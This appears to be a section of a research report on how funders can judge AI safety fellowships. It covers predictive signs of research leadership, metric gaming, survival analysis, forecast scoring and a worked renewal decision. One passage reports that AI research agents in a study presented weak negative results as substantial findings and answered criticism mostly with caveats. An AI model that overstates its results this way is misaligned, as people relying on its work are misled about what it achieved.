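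Among K99/R00 applicants who didn't win the award, 32.4% of those whose applications were discussed by the review panel later won a major grant, compared with 18.6% of those whose applications weren't discussed. The award can't explain this gap, so the reviewers picked up on a real difference between the groups. If the two groups were the same size, being discussed would predict a major grant with an AUC of about 0.59. The AUC would probably be higher if the winners could be included, since the panel rated them highest. Some of the panel's predictive success may also come from where applicants worked, because undiscussed applicants tended to be at institutions with less cancer funding.

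Panels are much worse at fine distinctions. In the Dutch competitions, applicants with higher ranks had better publication records before and after the decision, but neighbours in the ranking had about the same later success, except where the funding line fell between them. A funder could reasonably treat a rank in the top fifth as evidence that an applicant is better than one in the bottom fifth, but the difference between 12th and 13th place is probably noise.

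What we can learn from someone winning a grant also depends on what the panel rewards. At the National Cancer Institute, the research plan's score correlated 0.78 with the overall score, and the candidate's score correlated 0.65. Michaely and colleagues say that many reviewers at their institute consider the candidate most important. Both could be true, because reviewers at the cancer institute gave most candidates good marks and used much more of the scale for plans, and a score that hardly varies can't do much to separate applicants. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the panel should put more weight on the applicant's potential, since the award exists to develop people.

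The emphasis on writing in grant applications isn't all bad, because a lead has to write convincing plans. Michaely and colleagues complain that many promising applications fail because of how people write them. Such failures are unfair to the science, but they are still some evidence about the applicant's ability to raise money, and weaker evidence about their ability to direct others.

In the British competition, applicants who had already secured funding had about twice the odds of winning at the final stage, while applicants' paper and citation counts made no detectable difference. Previously funded applicants may have been better in ways the records don't capture, or reviewers may have treated earlier funding as a sign of quality. If reviewers did this, a long list of grants would partly reflect the influence of one early success on later decisions.

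### Whose money is it?

The same double counting can easily happen in AI safety, because the funder of a fellowship often funds its alumni too. Coefficient Giving, for example, has funded both MATS and Apollo Research, which a MATS alumnus runs. The grant to Apollo isn't independent evidence that funding MATS was a good decision, even if the grant itself was an excellent one. Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures has also paid for several other fellowships, so an alumnus can move from one program to the next on money from the same source.

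How much a second grant should add depends on who made the decision. Suppose that 10 of 100 former fellows will become leads, and that a funder backs 5 of those 10 and 15 of the other 90. A fellow with this grant has a 25% chance of becoming a lead. Now suppose a second funder also gives the fellow a grant:

| How the second funder decides | Chance that a fellow with both grants becomes a lead |
|---|---|
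| Judges everyone for itself, with the same accuracy as the first funder | 50% |
| Follows the first funder half the time and judges for itself otherwise | 30% |
| Backs everyone the first funder backed | 25% |

A second grant from the original funder belongs in the bottom row unless the funder has learned something new about the fellow since the first grant. A small donor who knows nothing about the fellow can still learn something from Coefficient Giving's grant, because it reflects the opinion of a funder with more staff and better information, but Coefficient Giving learns nothing from its own grant.

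A funder can use published grant records to check whether alumni's later grants reflect an outside opinion. For each grant a program reports, the funder can look up who paid and whether the payer was passing on someone else's money, as some intermediaries do. It can then ask the payer whether it relied on a reference from the fellow's mentor or from the original funder. In the 2025 MATS survey, 18 of the 20 respondents from the fourth and fifth programs (90%) had received funding since MATS. If, hypothetically, 12 of those 18 had got it from the fellowship's own funders, only 6 of the 20 (30%) would have funding that counts as an outside opinion. A program could find the real number in an afternoon.

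When fellowship alumni also win grants, it is harder to tell what the fellowship achieved. If a grant in AI safety helped as much as the Dutch grant did near the funding line, where it raised the chance of a professorship by 9 percentage points, then 30 grants to alumni would create about three additional leads. The grants might be worth their cost, but a funder could easily credit those leads to the fellowship, when giving the same grants to people who had never done it could also have created three leads.

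Using grants to predict leadership can also be circular. Under this report's definition, someone who gets enough money to start a group and hires two people is a lead, so the grant is part of the outcome, just as a faculty post is part of the K99/R00. To use grants as an early sign, a funder has to separate the grant from the outcome. For example, it could count a small first grant as the sign and check three years later whether the person directs others on money from another funder.

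### Grants and jobs

A paid job can provide a better outside opinion of a researcher than a grant. The employer sees the person's work, which is far more informative than a proposal, and pays monthly but can stop. A company also spends its own money, so AI safety philanthropists don't have to fund the job.

Fellowships also overlap with the employers of their alumni. Clay found that most of the alumni he could trace worked at non-profits, some of which depend on the same funder as the fellowships. Many MATS mentors work at the AI companies that hire alumni. If a mentor rates a fellow highly and then hires them, the program's records may show that one opinion as two.

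| Sign | Is it independent of the fellowship's funder? | What it shows about leading |
|---|---|---|
| Extension on the fellowship's own money | No | Little, if the fellow still works with the mentor |
| New grant from the same funder | No | The fellow can plan a project that this funder likes |
| Grant from an unconnected funder | Yes, unless it relied on the first funder | The fellow can plan a project and persuade a stranger |
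| Job at a non-profit with the same funder | Partly, since the employer chose the person | Depends on the role |
| Job at an AI company | Yes | Depends on the role |

Grants have an advantage in the last column. A new hire at a company may do excellent, well-paid work on other people's research questions for years, while even a small grant usually goes to someone with a research question of their own. But a job that comes with a budget and the authority to hire is stronger evidence than almost any grant to an individual, because the employer has trusted the person with every part of a lead's work.

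I think a grant from an unconnected funder is a stronger sign of future leadership than an ordinary research job, and a job managing staff is a stronger sign than either. No study of AI safety fellows has tested this ranking, and the biomedical evidence mostly compares researchers who won grants with those who didn't.

### A comparison that AI safety funders could run

Funders could measure the effect of their own grants by copying the Dutch design. They would need to score every application from a former fellow, then either fund strictly by score or draw lots among the applicants closest to the funding cutoff. They would also need to track rejected applicants as carefully as winners.

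If an early grant raised the chance of winning a later one from 10% to 26%, as in the Netherlands, a study would need about 90 applicants on each side of the funding line to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would need about 350 on each side to detect an effect on leadership as small as the Dutch effect on professorships, a rise from 19% to 28%. Few AI safety funders could reach even 90 on each side in one round, so most would have to pool several years of records or combine theirs with other funders'.

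Following rejected applicants would be useful long before there were enough of them to tell whether grants help cause leadership. Within a year, a funder could see how many had applied again, found money or a job elsewhere, or left the field. If most of the strong applicants had found other support, winning the grant probably did not determine who became a lead. If most had stopped applying, the funder would have a list of promising people to write to.

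## Do the measures lose their meaning when they are rewarded or when AI does the work?

The evidence linking early signs to later leadership comes from past careers. The link might not hold if funders start rewarding programs for these signs, or if AI systems start doing the work the signs used to reflect.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about rewarding a measure comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The looser version more common today is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

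*What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and births a year or so later, and the correlation isn't a coincidence. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples would marry without rings. Publishing papers could correlate with becoming a research lead for an equally good reason, and a program could still help its fellows publish more papers without producing any more research leads.

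Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how governments evaluate their own programs, argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" whatever it was supposed to track. In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

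Under Goodhart's law, rewarding paper counts would make them a worse predictor of who will lead. Under Campbell's law, it would also make the fellowship itself worse, for example if mentors stopped letting fellows try questions that might not produce a paper.

### Paying universities for papers

In 1995, the Australian government added publication counts to the formula that divided research money among universities. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that a refereed article in any journal earned a university about A$760 in 1996 and A$3,300 in 2002. She sorted journals into quarters by how often their articles were cited, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter.

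| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Australian hospitals, government laboratories and the national science agency were outside the formula, and their output didn't turn upwards at the same time. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. These comparisons are fairly strong evidence that the money caused the extra papers.

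Butler's claim that quality suffered is weaker. Her earlier article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia's rank for citation impact among 11 rich countries fell from sixth to tenth between 1988 and 1993. This drop came before the government paid for any publications, and before most of the growth in papers. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied to critics that universities knew about the policy and were already responding to it. That may be true, but then it is hard to tell when the money began to have an effect.

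van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and concluded that the quality of Australian research had risen. If paying for output affected quality at all, they argued, the effect was positive. Butler's answer was that academics had published more in high-impact journals, but their output in lower-impact ones had grown faster. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) describes the dispute as a clash of two one-sided views, and also finds that the share of papers in top-quarter journals tends to fall as output per researcher rises.

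Both sides can be right about the papers. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quarter of the journals, and the four numbers then grow as shown in the last column of the table. It then has 128 papers in the top quarter, which is good for its science. But those are 21% of its 598 papers, down from 25%, so you can infer less about an author from each paper.

Australia may also be an unusual case. *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* (2019) cites work by Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo, which found that the effect of such funding systems on the number of papers faded after a few years and that their average effect on quality was zero.

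### More papers, shorter papers

In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Michael Fire and Carlos Guestrin looked for the same pressure across all of science, using more than 120 million papers. Researchers who started in 1950 averaged 1.55 papers in their first ten years, while those who started in 2000 averaged 4.05. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014, and author lists grew. Fire and Guestrin conclude that the number of publications is no longer a good metric.

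The data in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* fit Goodhart's law, but the paper has no equivalent of Butler's hospitals, which here would be a group whose papers nobody rewarded. Author lists could also have grown because research now needs more kinds of expertise. Some of the paper's other evidence points more directly to gaming. It cites a survey by Fong and Wilhite, with more than 12,000 responses, in which most researchers disapproved of manipulating metrics but many felt pressure to do it. The published version also cites Fanelli and Larivière's analysis of more than 40,000 researchers. When they divided up the credit for co-authored papers, output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly fallen.

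These studies measure papers and citations, not who went on to lead research, so they don't show how much inflating a count worsens a forecast. The forecast gets worse only when some people inflate their counts more than others, because adding the same number of papers to everyone's count leaves the ranking and its AUC unchanged.

At the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, publication records predicted who would become a group leader with a ranking accuracy of 0.69. If those records were inflated by amounts that varied between people as much as the honest records did, and that were unrelated to who would lead, the accuracy would fall to about 0.64, assuming the scores follow bell curves. Ranking people by their papers would still be better than guessing.

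Evaluations of a program are much easier to distort than rankings of its fellows. In the earlier illustration of a surrogate index, each first-author paper raised a fellow's estimated chance of leading by 4 percentage points. A program that gave every fellow one padded first-author paper would appear to have added four leads per 100 fellows, even though the ranking of the fellows hadn't changed.

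### How a fellowship could raise each number

A program doesn't have to lie to improve its figures.

| Sign | Ways to raise it without adding leads | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| First-author papers | Split one project into two papers, or recruit mentors whose projects are nearly finished | Who proposed the question, and what the fellow changed |
| Grants | Have staff write the applications, or pass on the program's own money as an "award" | Who drafted the application, and whose money it was |
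| Mentoring roles | Give the title "mentor" to alumni who answer newcomers' questions | What each mentor decided, and who paid for the junior researcher |
| Retention | Offer alumni a few paid hours a month around the time of the survey | Each person's employer and hours on a fixed date |

A program could improve all four measures at once by admitting people who were about to succeed anyway, as the employment office did. Suppose two applicants compete for one place. The first has a 40% chance of becoming a lead without the fellowship and 42% with it, while the second has a 5% chance without it and 15% with it. If the funder rewards the program for successful alumni, the program will take the first applicant, although the fellowship would raise the second applicant's chance by five times as much. This would happen even if the funder waited ten years and counted research leads accurately.

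### Does gaming cost too much to be a problem?

Most people who run AI safety fellowships presumably want the field to succeed, and padding a record takes time they could spend on their fellows. The field is also small enough for a program to get a bad reputation for doing so. A funder considering 60 fellows can read their best papers, which the Australian government couldn't do with more than 24,000 publications a year.

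The Australian case is discouraging, though, because universities responded even though the stakes were low. In the 1990s the formula distributed around 5% of the government's block grants to universities, and publications determined 10% to 12.5% of that, or roughly half a percent of the total. Universities responded partly because some also shared out money internally by counting papers. The stakes may be higher for a fellowship, which may depend on one funder's renewal for most of its budget.

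Auditing helps against false entries. External auditors checked the Australian lists, and universities had to prove that any journal outside a standard index was peer-reviewed. After a sample audit, the government cut the kinds of publication it counted from 22 to four. But nearly all the growth in Butler's data consists of real articles in peer-reviewed journals, which would pass an audit. Checking also costs money, and Central Queensland University complained that it spent more on collecting and verifying its publications than they earned.

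Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but noted that another writer doubted it. Using several blocks tricks that raise only one of them, such as splitting a paper in two, which adds to a publication count but doesn't win a grant. A program can still score well on all of them by admitting people who are already nearly leads.

Better measures might be harder to game than a larger number of measures. Spain gave researchers a salary bonus for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and their output in indexed journals rose well above its earlier trend, as the government had intended. One comparison concluded that Norway's funding system, which takes publication quality into account, worked better than Australia's, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the comparison's evidence contradicts that conclusion.

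Citations are not a safe replacement for counts either. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, a study of the behavioural and brain sciences, found that neither measure had a meaningful relationship with errors in statistical reporting, the strength of the evidence or whether results replicated.

The argument that gaming takes too much effort also assumes that a passable paper takes a lot of work, which is becoming less true.

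### What AI agents have done in research

AI agents are systems that carry out long computer tasks with little human input. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can do the whole job of a machine-learning researcher. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credits for AI models, additional computing and web access. The human authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

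The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the credits unspent.

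Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different company's model and software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

The agents in that test received their questions from people, but in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose. The agent was given only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. In each of five consecutive runs on a laptop, it listed candidate questions, picked one, ran the study and revised the paper after a review by another AI model. All five runs produced a finished paper, and Fujimura reported all of them, not only the best. AI reviewers from other companies judged the papers to be at or near the level of a conference workshop, a lower bar than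 the conference itself, and rated their novelty low. No human expert graded them.

In Fujimura's 13 development runs, a sentence or two from a person seems to have largely decided which questions the agents chose. An agent given no research area chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours. Another, told to work on computer science, produced 15 candidate questions, 7 of them about compression, storage and caching, apparently because its instructions had limited its own storage. When Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about those. He also changed other parts of the instructions between runs, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

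Peer review is unlikely to filter out papers like these reliably. Kirgis and colleagues say submissions to AI conferences are growing exponentially, so conferences increasingly rely on inexperienced reviewers. The problem started well before agents could write papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If papers take little work to produce, a fellow or a program can submit many and report only the accepted ones.

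### Which signs should weaken?

The studies above measure what agents can do, not whether first-author papers now predict leadership less well. Nobody seems to have measured that link in machine learning before agents arrived, so there is no baseline to compare with, and what follows is inference.

Paper counts are the measure most vulnerable to these problems. In the earlier example of 100 fellows, 70% of future leads and 20% of the others had a first-author paper, and 28% of the fellows with a paper became leads. Suppose AI agents now enable half of the people in each group who would have had no paper to get one. The shares with a paper rise to 85% and 60%. Among 200 fellows, 125 would have a paper and 17 of those would become leads, which is 14%, or half the earlier rate. The AUC falls from 0.75 to about 0.63. Fellows without a paper still have a 4% chance of becoming leads, but they make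 up half as large a share of all fellows, so lacking a paper rules out fewer people.

Agents could also make some papers more informative. When execution was slow, a fellow with excellent ideas but mediocre coding skills could easily finish a fellowship with nothing published, while a strong coder with a mentor's good idea could finish with a first-author paper. If agents do the coding for both, the difference between their papers will depend more on their judgement. A reader who knows the topic could see that difference, but it wouldn't show in a count of papers.

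Coding tests should become less informative for a similar reason, though MATS's coding scores already had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Mentors' marks for research execution probably also reflect the fellow's own ability less than they used to. In grant applications, a convincing written plan used to be some evidence that the applicant could raise money, but fluent plans are now easy to produce, so a funder will learn more by asking the applicant to defend the plan in conversation.

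Papers written without the mentor are a less reliable sign of independence than they seem, because a former fellow with AI agents needs no co-authors. Good ideas are also weaker evidence than they used to be. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents proposed sensible directions. Fujimura cites a large study in which human judges found ideas from language models more novel than experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible. That advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

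The agents did worst at judging whether the evidence was good enough and at abandoning an approach that wasn't working. So a fellow who drops a weak project in week five and can explain why shows a skill that agents have not yet shown. Programs rarely record this, because an abandoned project doesn't lead to a publication. Mentors could add a line about it to their evaluations.

Whether a researcher directs other people should also remain informative, since AI agents don't do this. Employers told MATS they expect demand to move in this direction, towards research taste and the ability to direct AI systems, but this is a forecast by 23 interviewees. If they are right and junior jobs become scarce, retention may become a better sign than it is now, because staying is stronger evidence when many people leave.

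### Is someone who directs only agents a research lead?

The working definition of a research lead requires directing other people's work. A researcher who runs twenty AI agents alone doesn't meet it, even though they choose the questions, secure the computing resources, and may produce as much as a small team.

There is a good case for changing the definition. Supervising the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test would have required many of a lead's skills, such as noticing that a dataset was too small, refusing to accept a caveat in place of a fix, and insisting on a new approach while there was time and money left. A funder who mainly wants good safety research done has little reason to care whether people or agents ran the experiments.

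Directing AI agents doesn't require persuading them to join a project or developing their careers. Someone can be very good at directing agents but poor at hiring, or at telling a colleague that six months of work has failed. If a funder wants evidence that a researcher has directed people, early success with agents can't replace it.

The difference matters most to a funder who pays for fellowships because supervisors are scarce. A field short of supervisors can absorb fellowship graduates only if each lead takes on enough juniors, and a lead who works only with agents takes on none. Agents might eventually do so much of the work that the field needs far fewer juniors, but then it would also need fewer fellowships.

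## How can a funder use early signs in a renewal decision?

Suppose 6 of a fellowship's 60 fellows become research leads. The observed rate is 10%, but the program's true rate, the share it would produce over many such cohorts, could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21% (the 95% interval). About one cohort in thirty would have six or more leads if the true rate were 4%, and about one in fifty would have six or fewer if it were 21%.

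Comparing two programs takes far more people. If their true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of fellows a funder needs from each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference where there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To compare a 10% program with a 15% program, a funder would need 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 683 fellows from each. At 60 fellows a year, each program would take over eleven years to reach that number, and the funder would then have to wait for the last fellows' careers to develop.

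With one cohort of 60 from each program, the funder would detect the difference about one time in eight. Distinguishing a program where 5% of fellows become leads from one where 20% do would take about 75 fellows from each. So counting leads can show a large difference between programs but not a modest one, and a funder who has to decide this year needs other evidence.

### Fix the outcome and the date

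A funder should first write down what will count as success, before looking at anybody's career. Otherwise, a program can nearly always find some definition of leading research that fits an alumnus it favours. The definition suggested earlier for testing MATS's ratings would do, with a limit of five years after the program. The funder should also name the person who will check and the date of the check.

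Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, and even for the precise ones it could be difficult to find out what had happened.

When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they often write down predictions about it, each with a probability and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had reviewed 858 of these predictions and could not mark 115 of them true or false, partly because the criteria were vague or subjective. One example gives a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by a certain day, which anybody can check. Another gives an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. This is easy to score but useless as evidence about the grantee,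 because the funder decides the outcome.

### Trace the oldest cohorts

The roughly 157 people who went through the first four MATS programs finished three to nearly five years ago, long enough to show which early signs predicted leadership. Tracing all of them, at an hour each, would take one assistant about a month.

For the result to be valid, someone has to use dated papers and grant records to reconstruct each early sign as it stood at an earlier date, such as twelve months after the program. A mentor who knows that a fellow now runs a team will remember the fellow as more promising than they seemed then, so the person who records the signs should not know the outcomes.

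The answer would still be rough. If 10% of the 157 have become leads and a sign predicts this with an AUC of 0.65, the 95% interval would be about 0.50 to 0.80, which barely excludes guessing (0.50). Pooling three programs of that size would narrow it to about 0.56 to 0.74. No single program has much reason to organise this, but a funder that pays for several could require access to their alumni lists as a condition of its grants.

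### Compare cohorts at the same age

Older cohorts look better on almost any count because they have had more time. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives an average of 41.7 citations for fellows of the fifth MATS program and 2.2 for those of the ninth.

A funder can compare cohorts more fairly by counting only what each cohort's members had done by a fixed time after the program ended, such as twelve months. MATS has followed up at least one group at about five months, so there is little practical obstacle. The comparison can still mislead if papers became easier to write between cohorts, so it helps to also look at other programs' fellows from the same year as each cohort.

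Counting leads at a fixed age has a cost, because it throws away everyone who hasn't reached that age. Survival analysis keeps them. Suppose an invented program has run a cohort of 60 every summer since 2021, and in September 2026 a funder has to decide whether to pay for another. The five cohorts up to 2025 contain 300 fellows, of whom 17 have become leads. Dividing one by the other gives 5.7%, which is too low, since most of the 300 have had less than five years. Instead, the funder works out the chance of becoming a lead in each year after the program, using only the fellows who have been out that long:

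| Year after the program | Fellows not yet leads at the start of the year | New leads | Chance of becoming a lead that year | Share who are leads by the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 237 | 4 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 176 | 6 | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 113 | 2 | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 56 | 2 | 3.6% | 11.0% |

The second row starts with 237 people because four cohorts (240 fellows) have been out for two years, and three of those fellows were already leads. The last column comes from multiplying the yearly chances of not becoming a lead. After five years, the product is 0.990 × 0.983 × 0.966 × 0.982 × 0.964, or about 0.89, so about 11% have become leads. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

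This estimate is nearly double the naive figure, but its fifth-year data come only from the 2021 cohort. If that cohort had produced no new leads in its fifth year, the estimate would be 7.7%, and if it had produced four, 14.2%. The method also assumes that the 2025 fellows will follow the same path as the 2021 fellows, who entered a different job market.

Fellows who have left the field should stay in the table, counted as non-leads. Dropping them when they leave would mean assuming they were as likely to become leads as those who stayed, and would make the program look better than it is.

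### Combine the signs

How much a second sign improves a fellow's prospects depends on how much the two signs overlap. Suppose 10 of 100 fellows will become leads. Of those 10, 7 have a first-author paper and 5 have an outside grant. Of the other 90, 18 have a paper and 15 have a grant. If papers and grants are unrelated within each group, about 3.5 future leads and 3 others will have both, so a fellow with both has a 54% chance of becoming a lead. If the grant committee only funded people with papers, 5 future leads and 15 others have both, so the chance is 25%, the same as for a fellow with a grant.

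A funder can find out which is closer to the truth by counting how many traced alumni had both signs and how many of those became leads. The surrogate index does this more systematically by giving every sign a weight. But a common rule of thumb is to have about ten outcomes per weight, and the invented program has only 17 leads, so a model with six weights would mostly fit chance patterns in the data.

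With so few leads, a funder is safer choosing three signs in advance and counting how many each fellow has. A sensible choice is one sign for each part of a lead's job: working on their own question, having money from an outside funder, and directing someone else's work.

### Ask outsiders to forecast, then score them

An experienced researcher would notice a lot in a fellow's work that counts leave out. A funder can capture some of this by asking three or four outside judges to read each fellow's record and write down the chance that the person will be a lead by the agreed date. The judges shouldn't be the program's mentors or the funder's own staff, who have reason to hope the money was well spent.

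The Brier score measures how good such forecasts were. If a judge gave fellow *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the fellow became a lead and 0 otherwise, the score over *n* fellows is

(1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two judges assess ten fellows, one of whom later becomes a lead:

| Fellow | Became a lead? | Judge A | Judge B | Same 10% for everyone |
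|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 and 3 | No | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| 4 to 10 | No | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.046 | 0.131 | 0.090 |

Judge A's score is (0.6² + 2 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10. Both judges put the fellows in the same order, so both have an AUC of 1. But judge B's probabilities add up to almost three leads when there was only one, and B scores worse than someone who knew only the base rate. A funder who only had to choose one person could use either judge, but one who used B's numbers to estimate how many leads a cohort will produce would expect far too many.

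Averaging the two judges' forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.064, better than the average of their separate scores (0.088). The averaged forecast always beats the judges' average Brier score unless they agree completely, which is a good reason to use a panel.

The score to beat depends on the base rate. Prieto reports an average of 0.217 for Open Philanthropy's predictions, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. That was the right benchmark for his data, because about half of the predictions came true. With a base rate of 10%, saying 10% every time scores 0.09. A judge who scores 0.085 on fellows has therefore learned almost nothing about them, even though 0.085 looks far better than 0.217.

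Open Philanthropy's experience with grant forecasts suggests other cautions. Staff gave probabilities that were mostly about right, but they weren't good at telling which predictions would come true, and Prieto notes that they make most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Predictions in the lowest band, with an average probability of 6%, came true 12% of the time. If forecasts of a rare outcome such as leadership were off by as much, about twice as many researchers would become leads as predicted. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, often while writing the case for renewal. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions but had marked only 743 true or false, and another 487 were overdue for scoring. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and had results for 198. It judged its accuracy reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work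 to do on its forecasting.

The funder can't score judges' five-year forecasts for the 2026 fellows until 2031. To get some results sooner, it can also ask one-year questions, such as whether a fellow will have outside funding by August 2027. It can also show judges the 2021 fellows' records as they stood at twelve months, with names removed, and score their forecasts immediately because the five-year outcomes are already known. Some judges will recognise people in a field this small, so the funder should ask them to say when they do and exclude those answers.

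### A renewal, worked through

The hypothetical program costs $3 million per cohort of 60 fellows and has asked for funding to double the cohort to 120. Before looking at any evidence, the funder decides it would pay up to $2.5 million for each additional lead, meaning someone who would not have become a lead without the program.

Before seeing the program's results, the funder makes a best guess, called a prior, of the share of fellows who will become leads. Using MATS's figure of around 10% co-founders as a rough guide, it chooses 8% and gives this guess as much weight as results from 50 fellows, 4 of whom had become leads.

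The evidence from the five older cohorts is the 11% in the survival table. Because most of the 300 fellows have had less than five years, this estimate is only as precise as one from about 109 fellows whom the funder had followed for the full five years, 12 of whom had become leads. The revised estimate simply pools the two:

(4 + 12) / (50 + 109) = 10.1%

The result would be 8.8% if the funder had started from a sceptical 4% and 12.6% if it had started from 16%, so the starting estimate still matters after five years of cohorts.

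The funder then needs to estimate how many fellows would have become leads without the program. It traces 60 applicants who narrowly missed a place in 2021 and finds that 4 became leads. Its prior for this group was 6%, again given the weight of 50 people, so the revised estimate is (3 + 4) / (50 + 60), or 6.4%. The program therefore seems to add 3.7 leads per 100 fellows, or 2.2 per cohort. This may be slightly too high if these applicants were a little weaker than the fellows, or slightly too low if some of them found a place in another fellowship.

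So far the funder has not used early signs, which matter because the most recent fellows may differ from the older ones. Of the 120 fellows in the 2021 and 2022 cohorts, 24 had at least two of the three signs twelve months after the program. None of the 120 was a lead by then, but 7 of the 24 have since become one, compared with 4 of the other 96. In the 2025 cohort, only 6 of 60 fellows had at least two signs after twelve months. If the signs predict who becomes a lead as well as they did for the older cohorts, those 60 will produce 6 × 7/24 + 54 × 4/96 = 4 leads over a similar period, whereas the older cohorts produced 5.5 per 60. Scaling the estimate in proportion would lower it from 10.1% to 7.3%.

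The drop from 24 in 120 to 6 in 60 could also be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The outside judges, who read the fellows' work, gave the 2025 cohort an average chance of 8.7%. That is about halfway between the two figures, and the funder uses it.

| After considering | Fellows who become leads | Similar people without the program | Additional leads per cohort | Cost of each additional lead |
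|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior alone | 8% | 6% | 1.2 | $2.5 million |
| The older cohorts and near-miss applicants | 10.1% | 6.4% | 2.2 | $1.4 million |
| The 2025 cohort's early signs and the judges' forecasts | 8.7% | 6.4% | 1.4 | $2.1 million |

At $2.1 million per lead, the program is still within the funder's limit, so the funder pays for 60 places next summer. It refuses to double the program because the extra places would go to lower-ranked applicants and require many more mentors. If each extra place added a quarter less than an existing one, an additional lead would cost about $2.9 million. Without the early signs, the same calculation would have given $1.8 million, and the funder would have agreed to the expansion.

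Here the early signs changed the size of the grant but not the decision to renew. They also gave the funder a reason to ask whether the program has started putting every fellow on a mentor's project. The program still has roughly a one-in-four chance of adding no leads, and nothing the funder could learn by next summer would reduce that chance to nearly zero.

### The case for renewing on early signs

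Some funders would give early signs more weight, because these signs are the quickest feedback available and each year of waiting costs another $3 million. Nintil, a blog about how science works, describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and end the unpromising ones early. A funder could treat fellowships the same way by starting several small ones and keeping the two with the best first-year results.

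Nintil objects that the model takes the supply of projects as given. Researchers propose what they expect to get funded, so if they expect slow projects to be cut early, they won't propose them. Similarly, a fellowship director who knows that the funder counts papers after a year will avoid mentors whose research questions take three years to answer.

Risky NIH grants were renewed less often than safe ones between 1980 and 2015. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) compared the riskiest and safest tenths of 103,164 cycles of major project grants from that period. Where risk meant very uneven results, from breakthroughs to failures, the renewal rate was 9.5 percentage points lower for the riskiest grants. The gap was 11.1 points where risk meant work that disrupted its field, 6.9 where it meant moving away from one's earlier research, and 4.0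 where it meant studying what few others did. The gap was larger for scientists new to NIH funding.

The NIH's reviewers may have been right not to renew some of the riskier grants, and Azoulay and Greenblatt's data don't allow a causal conclusion. But among the grants that were renewed, the riskier ones later earned more citations in patents, which suggests that the bar for risky work was too high. If AI safety funders set a similar bar, they would hurt fellows, most of whom are newer to research than NIH grantees and less able to absorb a rejection.

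### The case for renewing on mentors and selection

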